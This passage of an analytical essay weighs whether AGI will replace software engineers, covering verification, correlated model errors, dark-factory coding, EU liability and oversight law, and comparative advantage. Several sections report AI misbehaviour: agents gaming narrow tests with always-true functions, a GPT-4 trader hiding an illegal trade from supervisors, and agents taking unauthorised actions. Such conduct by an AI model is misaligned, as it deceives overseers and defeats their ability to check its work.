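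Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have no attention to spare for them, and the data don't show which.

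If the apps are poor, deciding what is worth building remains a bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But app stores are a bad place to look for customers who build their own software. The tennis club's booking page has only one customer, so it would never appear in a store, and it could succeed without any ratings.

### A machine that can also decide

The main objection to using any of this evidence against the replacement argument is that the tools studied did only part of a software engineer's job. The machine in premise 1 can also frame a problem, question a customer, plan the work and decide when to release the software. Evidence that people were the bottleneck when AI mostly wrote code doesn't show that they will remain so once AI does the rest of the job.

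In Amdahl's law, p depends on what the tool can do and is not fixed at 26%. If a machine did 90% of the original work eight times as fast, the speed-up would be 4.7. If it did all of the work at that rate, p would be 1, the speed-up would be 8, and human work would no longer limit it.

AI's share of the work was already growing during the period Demirer and colleagues studied. Autocomplete only helped write lines of code, while later agents opened pull requests themselves. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Everyone in the study had adopted their tools by the end of that year, and several generations of models have come out since. Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on later stages. Cherny's account of his own team suggests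 that by the summer of 2026, Claude was already proposing some changes unprompted.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that general ability is different from knowledge of a particular company. An engineer who has spent ten years at a bank knows why the payment system rejects transfers at midnight, and perhaps nobody ever wrote the reason down. A newly installed AGI and a newly hired engineer would both lack this knowledge, and both could learn it by asking. It is a reason to keep the engineers who already have it, but a weak reason to hire and train new ones.

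The reply is stronger against looser definitions of AGI, which a system could meet while being poor at finding out what a customer wants. The objection from human-level ability works only if "human-level" includes making decisions and asking questions as competently as today's engineers do.

### First to be partly automated, last to be fully automated

Erdil and colleagues, who agree with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the near future, expected in May 2025 that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most engineering jobs. They compared this to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. People once wrote machine code by hand. Compilers now produce nearly all of it, and there are far more programmers than before. As AI took over the coding, engineers would spend more time defining what a program should cover,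 planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams.

The two accounts disagree about what happens next. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to take over those tasks too, but perhaps surprisingly late. They define full automation as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. This would require a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Such an AI could also do most other office jobs, many of which have fewer hard parts, so AI would probably have taken over a large share of them by then. Software engineering could therefore be among the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates but among the last that it automates completely.

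"Last" depends on this demanding standard. A company that went from 200 engineers to five would still need people with engineering expertise, so it wouldn't have fully automated the work, even though 195 engineering jobs would be gone. Erdil and colleagues also suggest that engineers could move into product management or executive roles until AI can do those as well. But those roles consist largely of deciding what to build and getting people to agree on it. If these are the hardest parts of engineering to automate, AI that could do them could probably do much of the managers' work at about the same time.

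A drop-in remote worker would come about as close to satisfying premise 1 as any system that works through a computer could. If AGI means such a system, Mechanize's forecast implies that engineering tasks would no longer require people at about the time AGI arrived. If AGI means only matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, it could arrive years earlier, while engineers were still working out what their customers wanted.

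## Whether human checking still adds anything

An AGI that matches good engineers will still make mistakes, as they do, so someone has to check its software. Verification means finding out whether software does what was wanted, not just whether it passes its tests, and Cherny was still doing this after he had stopped writing code. But an AGI that can do any cognitive task can also check software, so an engineer who checks its work improves the result only by finding faults that the AGI misses.

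Suppose a program has 100 defects. A machine reviewer catches 90 of them, and an equally good engineer also catches 90. Between 0 and 10 defects get past both, depending on how much their misses overlap.

| Overlap between the two reviewers' misses | Extra defects the engineer catches | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces (independent misses) | 9 | 1 |
| The engineer also misses 8 of the machine's 10 | 2 | 8 |
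| Complete (the engineer errs exactly as the machine does) | 0 | 10 |

The engineer's value comes from making different mistakes from the machine. A weaker engineer who caught only 60 of the 100 defects, but whose misses were independent of the machine's, would find six of the ten defects the machine missed, three times as many as the equally good engineer in the second row.

Human checking adds less as the machine improves. If the machine caught 99 of 100 defects, even a perfect engineer could find only one more, and that might take as many hours as finding nine did when the machine missed more. The company could also give the second review to another AI model, so the engineer's mistakes have to overlap less with the first machine's than the second model's do.

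### Whether machines miss the same things

There is good evidence that AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, even after allowing for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that errors overlapped more between models that shared a developer or underlying design.

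Estimates of how much AI models' errors overlap vary widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), 15 openly available models judged the same factual claims, and the correlation between their errors was only about 0.25.

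A standard formula turns these figures into missed defects. If two reviewers each miss 10% and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss this share:

0.01 + 0.09ρ

If the two models' errors correlate at 0.77, about eight of the 100 defects remain, and the second model adds almost nothing. At 0.25, about three remain, the same as with two people whose errors correlate at the human rate. These results come from forecasts and factual claims, so they are only a rough guide to code review. The models' errors may also overlap more when one judges the other's work than when both judge the same claims.

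The most important figure for engineers is how much the errors a person misses overlap with those a model misses in the same code. There is probably some overlap, since models learned to program from code that people wrote. For example, a programmer who forgets about leap years may not notice that a model's code ignores them too, because the model learned from thousands of programmers who made the same mistake.

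### Teams of people and machines

In the example, the engineer can only help, because every defect that either reviewer finds gets fixed. But many decisions require choosing between the two reviews, such as when the machine approves a change and the engineer rejects it. An engineer who overrules the machine when it is correct makes the result worse.

Chess players have the longest experience of checking a machine's work. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the following year played one in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had machines, apparently because they were better at judging which program to trust in each position. For years people cited this as proof that a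 person and a machine together beat either alone. Chess programs then became so strong that people could correct very little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, almost every game now ends in a draw.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it may make machines look more capable than they are at other work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on many other tasks, as they had in 2024. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary.

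The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person, but did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that teams had losses on decisions and gains on creating content, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

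The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Human-AI teams still beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked small samples of that work.

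Individual experiments show that adding a person can make an AI's results worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. The people were poor at judging when to trust the AI. In a test of medical diagnosis, the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

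This evidence doesn't show that people would harm the work of a machine that was only their equal. The 2024 analysis separated cases where the human was better from cases where the machine was better. Equality lies between them, so the average effect there might be close to zero. Comparing a team with its better partner is also a demanding standard, because an employer would have to know in advance which partner that is. If nobody can predict where the machine will fail, keeping both may be a sensible precaution.

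*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for expecting small gains. If a person's errors are too strongly correlated with a machine's, no rule that combines their answers based on their confidence can beat the better of the two, because when they disagree, both are mostly guessing. The result doesn't cover discussion, in which an engineer and an agent might arrive at a design that neither had proposed.

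Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they can't tell whether the division caused the improvement. This finding fits the reviewer example, since an engineer who rereads what the AI has just read is likely to find fewer problems than one who checks something else, such as whether customers can use the product.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

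Even if people still add something, they may be unable to keep up. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the main limit on what an economy full of AI agents can safely produce. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out / checker's experience

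AI can do software work at a lower cost as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having people check that work is much harder to reduce, because people gain experience slowly and some mistakes take a long time to appear. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but a bad choice of database may not cause trouble for two years. Experienced checkers can spot such a problem sooner, but they also charge more. If a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

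Companies will automate a task when an agent costs less than a worker, and they can afford to check the work when checking fits their budget. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks they will automate minus the share they can afford to check. If agents can do 80% of a company's tasks for less than workers would cost, and the company can afford to check 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. If better agents raise the first figure to 95% and the second doesn't change, the gap grows to 45 points. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents even for tasks they can't afford to check, especially when someone else bears the losses from failure.

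Software shows some sign of this bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding the causes of faults.

In the model, two processes widen the gap further. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so companies that automate it and hire fewer juniors reduce the future supply of checkers. The remaining experts produce training data each time they correct an agent, which helps automate their own work. Catalini and colleagues call these processes the "Missing Junior Loop" and the "Codifier's Curse". Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, though they point out that a computer can also automate any task it can simulate perfectly.

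Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI an illusory solution, even though its cost falls with the cost of compute. A checker with the same design as the agent has the same blind spots, so more of a company's work would pass inspection while hidden errors accumulated. Their model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people want by a penalty "much greater than one". They assume the size of this penalty rather than measure it, and the correlations of 0.25 and 0.77 imply very different penalties.

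The model by Catalini and colleagues also can't show that verification will stay human, because it defines human checking as checking what nobody has yet learned to measure. Once a check becomes routine, as a unit test is, it counts as execution, which agents can do. By this definition, people always do whatever checking is left, but the amount left could keep shrinking. Catalini and colleagues partly accept this, and call an economy that relies on human checkers unstable.

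The assumption is even weaker for an AGI. Verification is expensive because experienced people are scarce and have limited hours. If an AGI could learn to check as well as they do, thousands of copies could run at once. Like a person, each would still have to wait two years for the bad database to cause trouble. Shared blind spots are then the main reason to prefer a human checker, and the strength of that reason depends on how much the misses overlap.

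### Software that nobody has read

Some teams have already stopped reading code. At StrongDM, which sold software for controlling access to other systems, a team of three started in July 2025 with a ban on writing code by hand. McCarthy (2026), who was StrongDM's technology chief and one of the three, gives a second rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People call this kind of operation a "dark factory", after factories that leave the lights off because only robots work there.

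The agents soon began to take shortcuts. A function that always answers "true", for example, can pass a narrow test. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't tailor the code to them. A language model estimated how often the software would satisfy the user. Agents built imitations of Slack, Jira and other services that the product had to work with, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

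If an agent misunderstands how Slack works, the product and the imitation of Slack could contain the same mistake. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a partial safeguard. The team required its imitations to work with the public software libraries that programmers already use to connect to the real services, which gave the team a standard its own agents hadn't written.

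Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025. He was struck that the team was building security software this way, and worried about the cost, since McCarthy recommended spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Neither gives a defect rate, so their accounts show that the method can produce working software, but not how reliable it is. In March 2026, after the security company Delinea had bought StrongDM, Yubico (2026) announced a joint product with Delinea for such factories. The product requires a person to approve the riskiest steps, such as releasing software, with a physical security key.

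A team at OpenAI made human review of code changes optional and had agents do most of the reviewing. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that agents wrote the team's product, about a million lines of code, in five months, roughly a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. For a while, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote their standards down as rules, which agents now enforce. Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the product, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years.

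HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents, also tried working without reading its code in July 2025 and gave it up. In the talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, its chief executive, Horthy (2026), recalls a fault that no agent could fix. With the site down and users angry, the staff had to dig through code they had stopped reading three months earlier. Horthy blames training, which rewards a model when the tests pass, whereas the problems caused by a bad design appear months later, too late to influence the reward. He concludes that "for now we're stuck reading the code".

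Horthy concedes that he can't prove this, because no good benchmark measures whether a model keeps a codebase healthy. His bad experience was also with models now more than a year old. He doubts AI reviewers because a model able to recognise good code would have written it in the first place. That argument isn't convincing, since people routinely find mistakes when they reread their own work. Still, he says agents begin to struggle when a codebase is three to six months old, and the two more successful teams were describing code five to seven months old at most. All three companies also had something to sell.

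Human review doesn't guarantee that code is correct or that the reviewer understands it. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, announced that he no longer read his agents' code and relied on layers of automatic tests. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, says he first wondered how Martin could know the code was correct, then remembered that careful reading had never caught every defect. The programmer Addy Osmani approved a feature that passed its tests and looked right in the browser, then found a couple of days later that he couldn't explain how it worked. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, recommends saving human review for the riskiest parts, such as payments. Agents write so much code that this is probably the most a small team can manage.

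### What a proof can settle

For some software, a machine can check the code more thoroughly than any reader. An agent writes a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets a precise specification, and a separate proof checker tests every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The proof covers every case in the specification, while tests cover only the cases that somebody tried. People can rely on the result without trusting the agent or understanding how it found the proof. Catalini and colleagues treat mathematical proofs as an easy case for this reason.

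A proof that a program meets its specification can't show that the specification is right. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer list, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof would be valid even though every customer is missing from the output. To rule this out, the specification also has to require that every customer on the original list appear exactly once in the new one.

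Omissions from a specification are harder to notice in larger systems. Osmani imagines asking an agent to let users log in with their GitHub accounts. The login page has room for only three options, so the agent removes one that customers were using. A proof won't reveal the problem if the specification doesn't mention the existing options. A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and other software, and covers speed or security only if the specification does.

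Specifications are usually shorter than programs, so people have less to check when a proof shows that a program meets its specification. But an AGI could also review the specification and ask the company about any gaps it found.

### Doing what nobody asked for

The defects described so far were unintentional. A capable system may also understand what its users want and do something else, and the skill that lets it find errors could also let it hide them. Test scores measure ability, so a high score doesn't rule this out. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal trade and hid the reason from its supervisors. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions.

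The risk that an agent and its copy share bad motives is a better reason to keep a human checker than the ordinary overlap in their mistakes. If training has given an agent a tendency to do things its users wouldn't want, a copy probably has the same tendency and may approve the result. People can be dishonest too, but their motives have a different origin, so a programmer and an agent are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way about the same change.

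An engineer of equal ability might still miss something an agent had hidden well, and no team could read everything the agents write. Companies don't read everything their human staff write either. They limit what each person can do alone, and they do audits.

Suppose agents make 100,000 changes in a year, and 100 of them contain something that nobody asked for. Engineers who read a random 1% of the changes would have a 63% chance of reading at least one of the 100, and if they read 5%, the chance would be over 99%. They would miss most of the bad changes, but they would learn that the agents had a problem and could start looking for the rest. This assumes that the engineers recognise a bad change when they see it and that the agents can't tell which changes will be read.

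The number of auditors a company needs would depend on how much harm an agent could do and how much other evidence there was that it could be trusted. A company could need far fewer auditors than it once needed engineers to write the code. But the auditors would have to be very good at reading unfamiliar code, a skill people have mostly learned in the junior jobs that agents are taking over.

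## Who is responsible for the software

Even if engineers no longer caught any faults that an AGI missed, somebody would still have to answer for the software when it harmed someone. This seems to secure a role for people, because being answerable isn't a task. Nobody does it quickly or slowly, well or badly, so a machine can't take it over by becoming more capable. The argument has three steps:

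1. When software causes harm, somebody must answer for it.
2. An AI system can't, because nobody can sue it, fine it or take away its licence.
3. So a person has to stay in the engineer's role.

The argument is compatible with the first two premises of the replacement argument. It is an objection to premise 3, because it gives employers a reason to keep a worker after a machine has taken over every task.

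Answering for harm involves explaining what went wrong, paying compensation and being punished. An AGI could probably explain a failure better than an engineer who had never read the code. Compensation requires money, and only someone with something to lose, such as a career or their freedom, can be punished. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents in automated systems, Elish (2019) considers it reasonable to hold people accountable because society can't hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice.

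Step 2 is true today, but only because of how the law is written. Legislatures made companies legal persons and could do the same for AI systems, perhaps with compulsory insurance. This would change little, since owners or insurers would still pay the damages.

Step 3 is the weak step in the argument. Courts can make a company pay and regulators can take away its licence, whether or not it employs any engineers. When an employee's mistake injures a customer, the employer usually pays. If the public also wants an individual punished, the director who approved the release could be that person. Getting from "somebody must answer" to "an engineer must answer" requires the further premise that only a person who understands the software can properly answer for it. That premise is reasonable, but the law rarely requires the person who answers for software to understand it.

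### Liability for defective software

The EU's new liability rules hold manufacturers responsible for defective software but don't require them to employ engineers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is "any natural or legal person" who develops the product, has it developed or sells it under their own name. A company whose AGI wrote every line is therefore as liable as one that employs engineers. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

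The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had only a draft on 4 December.

The directive affects people like Januschewsky, who has worked in communications since 1989 and now builds his own tools with Claude Code. He planned to start testing his first app for other people in mid-December. Once he supplies it commercially, he will count as its manufacturer and will have to pay if a defect injures someone, but he won't have to hire an engineer.

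Liability without fault also makes an engineer's approval less valuable to a company. If a company could escape liability by proving that it had been careful, it might pay engineers to review the code just to have the evidence. Under the directive, the company is liable for a defect even if engineers approved the code, so paying them to review it is worthwhile only if their review prevents harm.

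The directive allows a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. If an AGI could easily have found it, a company that had relied on human reviewers might struggle to use this defence, which would give companies a legal incentive to use machine checking.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves trigger it, so a payroll program that underpaid 1,000 people would fall under other laws and contracts. Contracts can make the customer bear such losses. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by its AI agent.

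### The duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a person. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

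None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that already have safety rules. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The official reason, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

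When Article 14's oversight duty starts, it will create few jobs for engineers. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, the overseer will probably be a recruiter. The system needs controls for overriding and stopping it, but an agent could build them. The duty also applies only to high-risk AI systems in use, so a company whose agents write an ordinary booking website doesn't need a person to oversee them.

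### Signing without understanding

A stricter law could require an engineer to sign for every change to a program. But an engineer who signed 200 changes in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and would be held responsible for faults that nobody could have found in that time.

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

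In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled while it was driving. The driver may have been looking down, so she wasn't blameless, but other people had made the decisions that left her as the last safeguard.

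Supervising automated systems for long periods can also leave people less able to take over. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor more than they steer. They responded to a stall by raising the nose when they needed to lower it, and within four and a half minutes the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An engineer who had approved agents' code for ten years without writing any might be equally unprepared to take over when the agents failed.

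Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish is writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But they do suggest that an engineer's signature on a change is worth having only if the engineer has time to understand the change, enough practice to judge it and the authority to refuse it.

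### Professions that require a named person

Civil engineering has rules of this kind. American states license professional engineers, and the plans for a bridge or a large public building generally need the seal of a licensed engineer who prepared them or directly supervised the work. An engineer who seals plans without doing either can lose the licence. If an AGI designed a bridge, a rule like this would still require an engineer involved closely enough to take responsibility for the design.

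Most software engineers have never worked under a rule that a licensed engineer must approve their work. NCEES, which runs the American engineering licensing exams, introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Governments could make a licence compulsory, at least for software that can kill people. But a web service may change a hundred times a day, and each change could need approval, whereas a bridge's design is mostly settled before construction starts.

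Where software can kill people, regulators have mostly set rules for the product and the process instead of licensing the programmer. DO-178C, the usual standard for software in airliners, requires someone other than the developer to check the most critical parts, but allows a tool to do the equivalent work. In the United States, the duties for medical devices fall on the manufacturer. Aviation does hold one person responsible for each flight, but that person uses the software and doesn't build it. An American rule quoted by Elish makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on operating the aircraft.

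Rules that require a person in a job can also disappear. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and other systems. As automation took over that work, regulators allowed airlines to fly with two pilots and no flight engineer.

### Choosing to keep people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies could choose to keep people accountable however capable machines become, with engineers controlling AI as operators control cranes. They consider this a more resilient way to make AI safer than trying to slow the technology down.

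This is a proposal about what people should do, so no advance in AI could refute it. Whether people will do it is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability law and industry-specific regulation already provide most of the necessary barriers. But they describe software as a sector with "very few regulatory barriers", so keeping engineers in charge there would probably take new laws.

The comparison with a crane is less reassuring than it sounds, because a crane needs an operator to judge where to put the load, and an AGI could make that judgement itself. One crane operator also does the lifting of many labourers, so a society could keep people in charge of every machine and still employ far fewer workers.

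The usual objection is that if one company drops its human supervisors and nothing goes wrong, it can charge less than its competitors, who then have to drop theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless use of agents is still rare. Stories about agents deleting a company's live database spread widely because they are shocking, and they remind everyone else to be careful. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is too little data to detect an increase in poorly supervised use. Their reply is even weaker for an AGI, because working without supervisors would no longer look careless if the AGI rarely made mistakes that supervisors could catch.

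Dropping the checks can be what Catalini and colleagues call "privately rational", because other people bear much of the resulting harm. Suppose 20 reviewers cost a company $4 million a year and prevent $6 million of harm, of which the company would have to pay only $1 million. Dismissing them would save the company a net $3 million and leave everyone else $5 million worse off. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, dismissing them would cost it a net $2 million, so it would keep them.

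Liability can therefore justify paying engineers as long as the harm they prevent would cost the company more than they do. If a better machine meant that the 20 reviewers prevented only $1 million of harm, the company would save $3 million by dismissing them, even after paying for every accident. The reviewers would then keep their jobs only if the law required human reviewers or customers insisted on them.

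A requirement that applies to every seller in a market stops them from undercutting each other in this way. The EU can also reach foreign sellers to some extent. For example, its product liability rules can make an importer liable for a defective product from outside the EU. But companies in countries without the requirement could still build software more cheaply for themselves and for customers outside the EU, so EU companies would lobby against it.

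Insurers might also take responsibility for software. Catalini and colleagues expect a market in "Liability-as-a-Service", where firms sell results that they guarantee or insure. An insurer might require a human engineer if it found from its records that having one reduced claims. Otherwise, it would have no reason to charge less for software that an engineer had signed off on.

### How many engineers a requirement would keep

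The number of jobs depends on what the law requires a person to do. Suppose a bank has 200 engineers, and its agents make 100 changes a day to its payment system. An engineer can spend six hours a day reviewing changes.

| What the law requires | Review time per day | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays for any harm | None | 0 |
| One named engineer answers for the whole system | Up to that engineer | 1 |
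| An engineer signs every change (3 minutes each) | 5 hours | 1 |
| An engineer understands every change (2 hours each) | 200 hours | About 33 |
| An engineer understands the riskiest tenth of changes | 20 hours | 3 or 4 |

The requirement to understand every change is the only one that would keep a large share of the 200 engineers, and the only one likely to preserve many jobs as agents speed up. At 1,000 changes a day, the bank would need about 333 reviewers, more engineers than it had before it used agents. The bank would have a strong reason to make fewer changes, or to ask the government to limit the requirement to the riskiest changes.

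The engineers who stayed would write little code. They would read designs and selected changes, decide whether to approve releases, investigate accidents and explain them to regulators. Their work would resemble a safety inspector's, and a bank might need only a few such engineers.

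## Cost, comparative advantage and engineers' wages

Even if no law requires a bank to keep engineers, it might still employ some, because replacing them takes compute, which costs money. For an employer who only wants the software, a machine that can do all of a worker's tasks removes the need for the worker (premise 3) only if it costs less than the worker, including the value of other work the machine could have done.

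Compute bills are already large. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said in April 2026 that his team's compute cost was "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). The research firm Gartner expects AI coding costs to overtake the average developer's salary by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028*). These figures don't show that people are cheaper, since the compute is used alongside employees and may get far more done than they could alone. But compute is expensive enough that employers have to choose what to use it for.

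### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less to make it than a rival does, even if the rival is better at making everything. Suppose a company has an AGI running on one server and is thinking of hiring an engineer.

| | Bugs fixed in a full day | Features built in a full day | Features given up per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI on one server | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
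| Engineer | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The AGI is five times as productive as the engineer at fixing bugs and ten times as productive at building features. If the company has 20 bugs a day to fix, the AGI working alone spends all its time on them and builds nothing. If the engineer fixes four, the AGI can fix the other 16 in 80% of the day and build two features in the rest, so the company gains from employing the engineer even though the AGI is better at both jobs.

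Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied comparative advantage to a future in which AI is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment wastes $1,000, and the patient should see the human. Comparative advantage implies that people will have some kind of work, but in this example the AI does the engineering.

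Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage, as *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out. Suppose the company in the table can rent a second server for $100 a day. That server could fix the engineer's daily four bugs in a fifth of a day, so the company has no reason to pay the engineer more than $20 a day. The engineer still has a comparative advantage in fixing bugs, but nobody would take the job at that wage.

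When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that good jobs depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit because people can think without it, whereas energy and land are needed by both. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human care, and motor vehicles made better use of both. Smith would therefore restrict data centres if they threatened to take too much of the energy and land people need.

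For now, compute seems scarce. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more compute. Smarter models had made each chip more useful. If the rent on the second server rose from $100 to $150, the engineer would be worth up to $30 a day. But if a better model could fix 200 bugs a day on that server, the engineer would be worth only $3, even at the higher rent.

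### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, who defines AGI as the ability to do all valuable work with compute, has worked out what this reasoning implies for a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, counts physical work done through machines as well, and assumes that the supply of compute is finite at any moment but keeps growing without limit. (He sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI.)

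For each kind of work, the model has one equation:

work done = human labour + compute / α

α is the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If it takes 50 units of compute to replicate an hour of testing, then ten hours of human testing and 1,000 units of compute produce 30 hours' worth of testing. α is infinite for tasks that nobody knows how to automate. AGI makes every α finite, but some may be so high that automation is a waste of compute. Restrepo treats even a therapist's human touch as something that enough extra compute could make up for.

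He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests this may include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising out of control. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and possibly the work of academic economists.

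He doesn't classify software engineering, which probably includes both. The programs that run a power grid look like a bottleneck, but the economy could easily keep growing with a fixed number of tennis-club booking pages.

Suppose that only people maintained the grid's software. As compute grew, machines would do more of all other work, but the number of engineers would stay roughly the same. The shortage of grid maintenance would hold back everything else, so an extra hour of it would become increasingly valuable. Since α is finite, that value would eventually exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the work, and somebody would automate it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, but not to supplementary work, whose value may never rise that far.

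This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which AGI and people should apparently specialise in different things. Restrepo replies that the principle never required both sides to specialise. In the classic example of two countries and two goods, at least one country does. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. The server and the engineer already fit this description. The engineer only fixes bugs, but four a day is too few, so the AGI both builds features and fixes bugs. The engineer would still fix four a day if there were 1,000 servers and 20,000 bugs a day.

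People can therefore go on doing bottleneck work after AGI has automated it, but they lose their bargaining power. An hour of their work saves an employer α units of compute, so the most it can be worth is:

maximum wage = price of compute × α

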